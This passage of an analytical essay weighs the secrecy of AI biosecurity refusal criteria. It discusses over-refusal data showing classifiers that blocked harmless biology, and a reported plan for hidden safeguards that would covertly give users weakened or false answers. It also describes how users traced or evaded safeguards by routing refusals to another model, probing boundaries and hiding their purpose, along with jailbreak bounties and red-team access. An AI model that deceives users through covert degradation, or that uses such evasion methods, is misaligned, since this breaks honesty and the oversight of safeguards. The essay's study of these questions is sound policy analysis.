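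The same operator had built the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead. After the bans, the developer tested this arrangement with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test counted as a failure if any of them reached Claude. The developer therefore knew enough about the deployed boundary from Claude's refusals to plan around it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they had seen the written criteria or understood the reasons for them.

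The second case is more encouraging for Anthropic. A researcher planned risky virus experiments with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on the company's stronger models confined the work to its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers would have blocked the same requests even if their rules had been public, unless the researcher had used the rules to get around them.

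That researcher also exchanged thousands of messages with Claude before Anthropic stepped in. If each message had carried a 0.5 percent chance of a ban, the chance of sending even 2,000 without one would have been about 1 in 23,000. The comparison is loose, because ordinary research messages to a weaker model are not probes of the boundary, but it suggests that the real detection rate can be far below 0.5 percent when questions look like normal science.

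In the third case, a reseller passed on tens of thousands of messages within days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it. The last two cases involved the computational design of toxins, often with stated medical aims. The classifier mostly let this work through because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds.

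Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It also concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier alone cannot both permit the benefits and prevent the harm. A separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

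This evidence comes from Anthropic, which issued the bans, chose the cases as notable examples, and withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Outsiders cannot check whether the bans were justified, and the cases include only people Anthropic caught. But some of the findings count against Anthropic's own safeguards, which makes those findings more credible.

Bans have even less effect on systems that run elsewhere. For example, Anthropic banned a user who had designed a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The ban disrupted the design work, but the finished platform kept operating because it ran on local models.

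For biology, Anthropic proposes checking who the user is. It says the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users, supported by information about accounts and institutions and by keeping enough data to identify misuse. These measures would work even if the whole boundary were public.

### Delay and added cost

The defenders' case supports secrecy as a way to slow people down and make them spend more while the secret lasts. It doesn't show that a developer can permanently hide a boundary from people who keep using the system. Lewis and colleagues make a similarly modest claim: security by obscurity "may be unreliable, but its opposite may be even worse."

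The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. If a vaccine or a better safeguard arrives within the six months that the guild's rival would lose, the delay may prevent the harm altogether. But Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more hazardous as techniques get cheaper, so a delayed attacker may be better equipped.

Secrecy can also delay defenders. In one of their examples, scientists reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins appeared unable to neutralize, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. This severely limited the number of groups that could work on countermeasures. It also delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed, which came only when other laboratories eventually received samples and their tests contradicted the original finding about antitoxins.

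A developer cannot take back its confidential criteria once it publishes them, so it still has good grounds to wait while it is unsure how dangerous it would be to reveal a particular reason behind them. This is an argument for reviewing each secret from time to time, since some of the uncertainty will clear up and some of the reasons will become common knowledge.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for the detailed reasons for the boundary and for a fine ranking of dangers. Most observers cannot recover this information from blocked requests, and it would help novices the most. The case is weaker for the exact boundary, which a patient person can partly trace, and weakest for the list of covered topics, which developers largely announce themselves. It applies only to publication. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who receives hazardous information as an alternative to both openness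 and secrecy. Under that approach, a developer could show its reasons to vetted reviewers without publishing them.

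## The case for hiding individual decisions as well as the rules

If visible refusals reveal a developer's rule, the developer could hide the refusals as well. The system could give a false or weakened answer without telling the user, so that a prohibited question looks like any other. Or it could refuse so many questions that any one refusal reveals little about which information is dangerous.

Database researchers have studied this choice for decades, in a field called controlled query evaluation. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet's *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (1983) examines when a refusal reveals the secret it is meant to protect. Biskup and Bonatti's *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (2001) compares refusals with false answers. Controlled query evaluation deals with any fact in a database, whereas Kenthapadi and colleagues designed simulatable auditing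 for statistics such as totals.

### Lying and refusing in databases

Biskup and Weibert describe the basic procedure in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*. An administrator lists the potential secrets, which are facts the user must not learn if they are true. A program called a censor keeps a log of what the user already knows. When the user asks a question, the censor checks whether the true answer, combined with the log, would reveal a secret. If it would, the system either refuses or gives a false answer, which researchers call lying. The secret is safe if a database in which it was false could have produced the same replies.

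Suppose the magicians' guild has a database of 1,000 performers, 30 of whom use a hidden helper. The guild wants to protect those 30, but it doesn't mind if people learn that a performer works alone. Someone asks whether Ana uses a helper.

| The guild's method | Reply if Ana uses a helper | Reply if Ana works alone | What someone who knows the method learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only when the true answer is secret | Refusal | "No" | Whether Ana uses a helper |
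| Refuse in both cases | Refusal | Refusal | Nothing |
| Lie when the true answer is secret | "No" | "No" | Nothing |

The first method works only if the asker doesn't know what the guild is protecting. For all they know, the guild hides the names of performers who work alone, so a refusal could mean yes or no. Someone who knows that helpers are the secret, and how the censor decides, can tell that a refusal means yes. To prevent this, the guild must also refuse when the true answer is a harmless no. According to Biskup and Weibert, earlier research had concluded that, in general, a censor must be more restrictive when the user knows the policy.

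This gives developers a reason to keep their written criteria confidential even if the criteria contain nothing dangerous. While outsiders don't know the rule, a system can refuse fewer questions without revealing secrets. The benefit of secrecy shrinks as people learn the rule, and developers of biological safeguards already announce most of what their boundaries cover.

The other two methods protect the secret equally well but have different drawbacks. If someone asks about all 1,000 performers, the second method makes the guild refuse 970 questions it would have been happy to answer. With the lying method, the guild answers every question and 970 of the answers are true, but nobody outside the guild can tell which 30 are false. Anyone who knows the method will therefore ignore every "no," while others will believe 30 false statements.

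Lying can also fail. Suppose Ana and Ben both use helpers, and the database has truthfully confirmed that at least one of them does. If someone then asks about Ana, "yes" exposes her and "no" exposes Ben. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) calls this a "hopeless situation," because the censor has no safe lie left. One solution is to treat more answers as harmful from the start, so that the database would have lied when asked whether either of them uses a helper. Another is to refuse whenever no safe lie remains. Biskup and Bonatti showed in later work that combining lies and refusals can distort fewer answers than using either alone. More recently, *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the distortion for a more complex kind of database.

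A system that only refuses has the advantage that everything it does tell the user is true. Biskup and Weibert give the example of a hospital, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication. The drawback is that users notice a refusal immediately.

None of the guarantees in this theory carry over to a language model. The theory assumes that the censor can work out every logical consequence of an answer and has an accurate log of what the user knows. An AI developer doesn't know what a user has read, and the user can open a second account or compare answers with a friend.

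### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried hiding decisions in June 2026, under a short-lived policy on requests about AI development. The biology and cybersecurity blocks in the same product were visible from the start.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the card that Anthropic has since replaced. In it, Anthropic announced safeguards against work such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialized chips. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user." The model would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, and retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated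 in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the company expected some developers to ignore the ban. The revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that objections began within hours. Critics argued that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them it won't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, complained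 that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that it let Anthropic use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

The day after the release, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguards. Willison reproduces the explanation from the company's developer account. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said hidden safeguards could be aimed at requests more narrowly, with very few false positives, so Anthropic could release the model sooner. The company called this the wrong tradeoff, apologized, and said users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

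Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, an older model, but the restriction stayed in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

Anthropic's explanation matches the guild's choice between 970 needless refusals and 30 lies. Hiding the decisions let the company interfere with few requests. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible safeguards. But the 0.03 percent is Anthropic's own estimate, and users could hardly check it while the interventions were hidden.

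It is also unclear whether users would have noticed the weakened answers. They learned about the safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it, and it was in place too briefly for a thorough test. According to the system card, early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, so weakening a model can have conspicuous side effects. Anthropic does not report whether users could have detected the safeguard in the released version.

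In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's reasoning about probing but thinks its decision was a serious mistake. He writes that a visible switch to another model gives everyone an "oracle" for what triggers the classifier, so the developer has to block much more to compensate. But if users know that the system may secretly alter its answers, they will suspect tampering whenever an answer looks odd. He would rather see a visible block on 0.3 percent of requests than have people worry about 3 percent of them. If the system altered its answers to only 0.03 percent of requests, at most one in a hundred of those worries would be justified.

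### Hidden decisions in biology

Hiding individual decisions would have advantages in biology. Someone who sees a block knows to rephrase the question or try another system. If they received a plausible wrong answer instead, they might spend weeks acting on it, and they would have no clear yes or no from which to trace the boundary. Anthropic's visible safeguards provide much better evidence of where the boundary lies. According to the system card, when a program sends Fable 5 a question that the classifier blocks, the reply includes a reason and a category in a standard format. Software could collect thousands of these decisions automatically.

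For biology, Anthropic chose broad, visible blocking. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, so a block revealed little more than that the classifier had recognized the subject. According to the Fable 5 system card, the company put robustness and coverage first to release the model sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise afterward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, still lists additional safeguards for biology. Broad, visible blocking never misleads anyone, but it blocks many harmless questions.

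False answers would be much more dangerous than refusals, because most of the people who received them might be innocent. Suppose the guild's assistant gets a million questions, of which 100 come from rivals trying to expose a trick. Its classifier flags 90 of these and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000 questions. About 92 percent of the flagged questions come from people who mean no harm. They lose some time if the assistant refuses to answer, but a carpenter who relies on a false weight limit for a stage trapdoor may be injured.

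In biology, a doctor could rely on a false answer when treating a patient, or a researcher could spend months on an experiment that was bound to fail. They might not discover the cause. Anthropic reports that people who tested the chemistry knowledge of Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, found that it stated quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. The testers could tell which was which only by recalculating them. Those were ordinary mistakes, but a deliberate error could be just as hard to recognize.

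A determined actor with some expertise could test whether a model has been secretly weakened. Suppose a model usually answers 90 percent of the questions on a topic correctly, and a hidden safeguard lowers this to 50 percent. A tester asks 20 questions to which they already know the answers, and concludes that a safeguard is active if the model gets fewer than 15 right. If each answer is independent, this test will wrongly flag a normal model about 1 percent of the time and miss the safeguard about 2 percent. Someone who didn't know the answers could put the same questions to several companies' models and look for one whose answers repeatedly differed from the rest.

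Such a test would show that a safeguard covers the topic, but not exactly where its boundary is. It would also often miss a very narrow safeguard. If the developer weakened only one answer in a hundred, a random set of 20 questions would have only an 18 percent chance of including at least one with a weakened answer. Hidden decisions could therefore protect the boundary better than visible ones do, especially from novices, who are the least able to recognize a wrong answer. But a student or a doctor working outside their specialty may be no better at recognizing a wrong answer than a novice who intends harm.

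Honest users also cannot appeal a decision they cannot see. Someone who gets a visible block can complain, consult another source or apply to a program for vetted scientists. If the model gives a false answer instead, the user doesn't know to do any of these things, and the developer loses complaints that could have helped it find false positives.

A less harmful option is to leave out details without stating anything false, as OpenAI's models do in their general answers on dual-use biology. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company already limits some answers in ways users cannot see. A doctor who receives a vague but accurate answer can look for the missing details elsewhere if they realize something is missing. The system could flag the omission, but that would again reveal its decision.

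## The case that secrecy falls mainly on legitimate critics

A critic who thinks the developer has drawn the boundary badly has to convince other people, while someone who wants to misuse the model does not. The critic therefore needs a method they can publish and results that others can check. Their university may also require ethics committee approval before the study starts.

Suppose a critic suspects that the guild's assistant wrongly blocks about 10 percent of harmless questions about stage equipment. To estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the critic needs to ask roughly 385 questions. A rival who wants to expose a trick needs only one answer that the assistant should have withheld. Suppose also that the assistant mistakenly answers one dangerous question in 20, and that each question from either person has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to a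 ban. The rival then has about a 91 percent chance of getting an answer before a ban, while the critic has about a 15 percent chance of finishing the survey.

These figures assume that the guild cannot tell the critic from the rival. If the critic's harmless questions carried only a tenth of the risk, the critic's chance of finishing would rise to about 82 percent. But only the rival would open a new account after a ban and continue.

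### Testing can cost researchers their accounts

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. They found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws, including ways past a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven.

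Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing work. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney made returning difficult by blocking credit cards and email addresses. By contrast, the operator in Anthropic's September report regained access within days of a ban. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how users in that report hid their location and the purpose of their work, which a critic who has to publish their method can't do.

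The threat of losing an account also affects what researchers choose to study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some pick less important risks because these seem less likely to cause trouble, and some share their findings only with close contacts. Official access programs seemed to favor people who knew someone at the company. As a result, honest testers can end up avoiding the weaknesses that malicious users exploit.

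This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risks deterred from doing such research, so it may understate the problem. But they also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and their research was about AI in general rather than biology.

Longpre and colleagues propose a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it promises not to penalize their accounts, and to reinstate any that it suspends by mistake. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, and universities or nonprofits could decide which researchers to admit. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal,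 although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear.

Some of the burden on critics comes from the terms of use, not from secrecy. A safe harbor would ease that burden while leaving the written criteria secret. If a developer published its criteria but left its terms unchanged, a critic could still lose their account for testing whether the system followed the criteria.

### Questions cannot test the reasons

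Even a critic who could ask a model unlimited questions could not check everything. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only question a system and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine and modify the model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as documents, training data and internal test results.

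When the guild's assistant refuses to discuss mirrors, the cause might be a list of forbidden words, a classifier or the main model. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box auditors cannot study a system's filters separately from the rest of it, so a critic would not know what the guild needed to fix. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by asking questions, but no finite number of questions can guarantee that none remain without further assumptions.

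White-box access would solve some of these problems. For example, an auditor could retrain a model slightly to see whether it still has knowledge that it does not normally reveal. But the developer's reasons for a rule are not in the model, so anyone who wants to dispute them needs outside-the-box access, including the written criteria and the evidence behind them.

Black-box access still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can easily question an AI system many times, and the answers show how it behaves in practice. A critic who finds that the guild's assistant won't explain how to clean a mirror has a valid complaint, whatever caused the refusal.

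Safeguards have also made black-box results harder to interpret. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on its biology tests than older models in the same family, because their developers have added refusals. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the newer models know less. SecureBio still finds a clear rise in capability over time, even when it counts refusals against a model's score.

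Developers can give auditors more access without publishing their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through a restricted connection or at a secure site. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and laws on independence, like those that govern financial auditors, could discourage leaks. OpenAI has shown its biological content policy to the UK AI Security Institute, so its criteria can be shared with at least some outsiders.

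### How hiding a rule can make its decisions worse

Secrecy may also make a rule less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a bank deciding who gets a loan. Applicants can change some of what the bank looks at, perhaps by holding several credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that expects this can make its rule stricter to compensate. But if it keeps the rule secret, applicants have to guess it from the bank's decisions about people they know.

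Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as follows:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. err(f, f̂) is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when they adapt to their guess, and err(f, f) is the share when they adapt to the real rule. If err(f, f̂) is larger than err(f, f), the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

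Suppose the bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of at least 50, and any applicant can inflate their score by up to 10 points. The bank sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank hides the mark and applicants guess that it is 57. Someone with a true score of 52 inflates it to 57, while someone with 58 does nothing because they believe they have already passed. The bank rejects both. Although the guess is only 3 points off, the bank rejects every qualified applicant with a true score from 50 to 59. If they make up 20 percent of all applicants, the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. If applicants had guessed 63, the bank would have rejected only the qualified applicants with 50, 51 or 52, because they would have thought they could not reach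 the mark.

Secrecy can also lower the bank's error rate. It changes the outcome only for people who would have passed if they had known the rule, so it helps the bank when they are unqualified and hurts it when they are qualified. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must raise the error rate if this group's share of applicants is more than twice the bank's error rate under a published rule.

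For example, suppose a published rule misjudges 3 percent of applicants, and keeping it secret changes the outcome for 8 percent. Any unqualified people among the 8 percent would have passed by mistake under the published rule, so they make up at most 3 percent of all applicants. The other 5 percent or more are qualified people whom the bank now rejects. The price of opacity, meaning the increase in the error rate, is therefore at least 2 percentage points.

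Ghalme and colleagues also simulated how applicants would respond to a secret rule, using data on 20,222 loans from the lending website Prosper. When the simulated applicants had few earlier decisions to learn from, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the qualified applicants lost out because they did not know the rule. Even with 4,096 earlier decisions, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points. People with few social connections were especially disadvantaged because they had fewer decisions to observe.

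A scientist whose question is blocked under a secret biological boundary may reword it or explain its purpose, relying on what colleagues have learned about which questions get through. Someone in a large laboratory will hear more of this advice than someone who works alone. A scientist who guesses wrongly may waste time on wording that still fails, or give up on a question the system would have answered.

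But the calculation counts every mistake equally. Suppose hiding a rule makes a system block 200 more harmless requests and one more dangerous request. The price of opacity is positive, but a developer who considers a dangerous answer 1,000 times worse than a needless block would still hide the rule. The bank's published rule also works so well because the bank knows exactly how far applicants can inflate their scores, whereas an AI developer doesn't know how well an attacker can disguise a request.

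Biological criteria could teach something dangerous if they included the reasons behind them, whereas a loan applicant who reads the bank's rule learns only how to pass. The lending model also includes no critics, because everyone in it wants a loan and nobody asks whether the bank should lend to people with a score of 50. It therefore supports the claim that secrecy harms honest users, especially isolated ones, but it does not show that a developer would be safer if it published its criteria.

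### What critics could not check in 2026

Fable 5 blocked ordinary biology questions when it launched in June 2026. That month, a guest essay by an anonymous biologist, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, complained that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic's August update allowed many more questions of both kinds. The company had already planned such an update, so the essay may not have influenced it, but anyone, including Anthropic, could observe the problem that the essay described.

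Anthropic's own figures were less useful to biologists because an overall average could obscure a large effect on one profession. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports the company's statement that Fable 5 handled 95 percent of cases without switching to a weaker model. If 4 percent of all questions were about biology, the system could reroute every one of them and still reach 95 percent overall.

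The anonymous biologist could not examine the evidence behind the safeguards. Anthropic's system card reports results from automated tests for biological risk, but the essay points out that outsiders can't see the input data, settings, model answers or how the company graded them. The biologist therefore looked at BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic test of how well models analyze biological data, which people can inspect after a short application. The essay says one question asks which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes are from mice. Another asks for a species name as it appears in a particular database, but the answer key gives a different name.

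These errors are weak evidence about the confidential tests, which cover different material. The biologist concedes that those tests could be fine and that some of the criticisms of BioMysteryBench could be mistaken. Mechanize, which sponsored the post, builds training environments and tests for AI companies, and the post relies partly on Mechanize's own writing about technological progress. But the biologist had to argue from a different test because Anthropic kept the relevant ones confidential.

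The essay also argues that anyone who claims a technology is unusually dangerous should have to prove it. Anthropic could not fully prove this in public without revealing information it considers hazardous, but it could prove it to independent reviewers with access to its confidential data.

Outside reviewers made a similar request after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. They wanted a third party to see all of the confidential data and publish its conclusions. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers, who had only the public evidence, agreed that this was probably correct, but they objected that the finding depended heavily on the judgment of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Anthropic had given outside groups a version of the model to assess other risks, but it had not disclosed any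 independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

Their complaint was about what the model can do, not which questions it blocks. The two are closely related, because a developer's estimate of the danger affects how much the developer blocks.

Independent checks are especially important when a developer has its own interests in biology. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. The article also notes some skepticism about Anthropic's claim to have found possible weapons-related use of its systems. It offers no evidence that commercial interests influence which questions Anthropic blocks, but outsiders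 who cannot see the criteria cannot rule this out.

### What developers offer instead

Developers can point to their consultations with outsiders, such as Anthropic's in August on its classifier's new rules, which gave some people a chance to criticize the actual criteria. But in its announcement, Anthropic did not name the experts or say whether they disagreed about anything. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company has a conflict of interest when it chooses its own evaluators.

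Developers can also point to their programs for vetted scientists, such as Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the program includes that model, and by default, the company requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their safety and security controls and how they plan to use the models. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

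Vetted-access programs let scientists continue their research. Scientists with access could also compare the version they can use with the public one and learn more about where the boundary lies. But Anthropic and OpenAI present the programs as ways to use their models, and neither mentions a right to read the criteria or challenge them. An institution might also hesitate to criticize a company that could withdraw its access. Journalists and independent scientists may not qualify for access.

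Suppose a theater complains that the guild's assistant won't answer questions about mirrors, and the guild gives the theater's staff special access. The theater can now clean its mirrors, but the rule still applies to every other theater. The people best able to explain why the rule was wrong also have less reason to keep complaining.

Anthropic invites users to comment on its safeguards, and anyone can report a harmless question that the system blocked. But a user who doesn't know which rule blocked a question can't say much about whether the reason for it is sound.

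Anthropic also pays outsiders a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past all of a model's safeguards at once, according to a 2025 company document. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that one researcher received $25,000 for finding one, and that the company removes users who persistently try to get around its safeguards. The bounty rewards people who show that the system lets too much through, so someone who proved that a blocked subject was harmless would not qualify.

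A developer could instead let vetted critics read the criteria and the reasons for them. A university or nonprofit would choose these reviewers, as Longpre and colleagues propose for safety research in general. The reviewers would sign the kind of confidentiality agreement that Casper and colleagues describe, then publish their judgment without the hazardous details. Each reviewer would be another person who could leak the criteria, and the public would still have to take the reviewers' word for what they had read.

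## How closely refusals match the written rules and the actual hazard

A system's refusal to answer a biology question is strong evidence that the system enforces a boundary there, weaker evidence that the developer's rules cover the question, and often very weak evidence that the answer would be dangerous. The best-documented case is the biology classifier on Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company launched in June 2026 and replaced two months later.

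### The Fable 5 biology classifier

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. In its June 9 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it no longer trusted that approach because it worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for very risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In a test drawn from gene therapy, the models outperformed specialized software at a step that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

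Anthropic therefore kept the narrow classifiers and added much broader ones. It expected most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

A small pseudonymous study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested the new model on 120 multiple-choice exam questions from a public collection, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. It blocked none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

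Of the 30 questions in school biology and virology, only four got through, all of them about virology. That difference could be luck, since if the classifier treated both subjects alike, all four would be virology questions about 5 percent of the time. The study is better evidence that the classifier blocked even elementary material, such as a question about natural selection in giraffes.

Judged by actual hazard, the giraffe block was a false positive, because the question is harmless. But Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch, so the block roughly matched its policy. Under that policy, the mistakes were the four virology questions that got through. Someone who saw only the decisions could easily have concluded that the giraffe block was the mistake and that the virology questions were handled correctly.

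On August 7, Anthropic announced the replacement. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to exempt more harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules. This change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

Users could now expect Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and teach biology, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Requests that Anthropic considered dual-use still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. These included some in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

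A diagram in the announcement sorts content into four bands: clearly harmless, very likely harmless (the safety margin), dual-use and clearly harmful. At launch, the classifier's boundary was far toward the harmless end, so the classifier blocked the margin and more. The August update moved the boundary toward the dual-use band but left part of the margin blocked.

The diagram shows what Anthropic was aiming for. Its caption says all dual-use content triggers the classifier, while Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says only that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology questions are blocked. Neither document includes the constitution, so an outsider can read which fields the boundary covers but cannot compare a particular block with the rule behind it.

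### Comparing decisions before and after the change

Suppose someone saved 1,000 questions that the classifier blocked in June and asked them again after the update. If Anthropic's average held for them, Fable 5 would now answer about 850. Sorting those 850 by subject would give a good picture of what the company had decided to release, and comparing them with the 150 still blocked would show roughly where the new boundary lay.

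The comparison would not show why any question's result changed, because Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier at the same time. The old rules might have forbidden a question about a blood test that the new rules exempted, or they might have allowed it and the old classifier misread it. Telling these explanations apart would require both constitutions, or a classifier with only one of the changes. It would also be unclear whether the 150 questions that stayed blocked were dangerous, part of the safety margin, or blocked by mistake.

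The average may also not apply to a specialist's questions. If nine in ten blocked questions were everyday ones, Anthropic could reach 85 percent by unblocking 94 percent of those and none of the specialist questions, and a virologist would notice no improvement.

The same question can also get different results at different times. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that a journalist there asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, and the system switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, or the classifier may have classified the same question differently each time. Asking once on each day cannot distinguish these possibilities. There was little time to collect a larger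 sample of the launch version's behavior, because Anthropic suspended access to the model on June 12 under a US government directive.

The August update briefly allowed a cleaner comparison. According to Anthropic, the new classifier reached the company's own apps and platform on August 6, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were to follow. Until then, someone with accounts on both an updated and an outdated service could have asked both the same question on the same day. That would rule out the passage of time as an explanation for any difference in the answers, but it would not separate the effect of the new rules from that of the retraining.

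Visible fallbacks also give a coarse ranking of how seriously Anthropic takes different questions, which a single refusal would not. Opus 5 has its own safety systems, so it may refuse a question that Fable 5 has passed to it. Anthropic probably takes a question that both models refuse more seriously than one that Opus 5 answers. But the ranking also depends on the models' abilities. Anthropic may let Opus 5 answer because it is less able to help with the task, even if the same task would be dangerous with a stronger model.

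### Tests with concealed hazards

An experiment can separate the effect of wording from the effect of danger by using harmless requests that sound alarming and dangerous requests that sound ordinary. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to complete tasks in several steps. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, and many of these tasks mention subjects that could set off a filter. They also invented 46 tasks that read like ordinary laboratory work but conceal a hazard, which becomes apparent only when the agent analyzes the attached data.

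The researchers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with the software that lets it act as an agent. They ran every task three times in each configuration. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a result they could score.

| | Routine tasks | Tasks with a concealed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 61 | 46 |
| Lowest refusal rate among the 16 configurations | 7% | 1% |
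| Highest refusal rate among the 16 configurations | 74% | 62% |

Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which stopped requests before the model could reason about them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks and the model declined another 4 percent.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond mainly to surface wording. The stronger evidence for this is that alarming-sounding routine work drew more refusals than plain-sounding hazards did. They also point out that configurations that refused many routine tasks refused many dangerous ones (correlation 0.91), but this is weaker support than it seems, because a strict system refuses more of everything. The two rates would rise together even if every system could recognize danger fairly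 well and they differed only in strictness.

The specialists built that contrast into the test by writing dangerous tasks that avoid obvious warning words. The results show that wording can affect refusals more than danger does. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, where some people with harmful aims may state them openly. Some refusals of routine tasks may not be errors. The researchers say these tasks are not perfectly safe and that each developer may reasonably set a different threshold.

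The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it. Some models then recognized slightly more of the concealed hazards. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of them, compared with 13 percent when asked to perform the tasks. The filters blocked so many of these runs that few were left to evaluate, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

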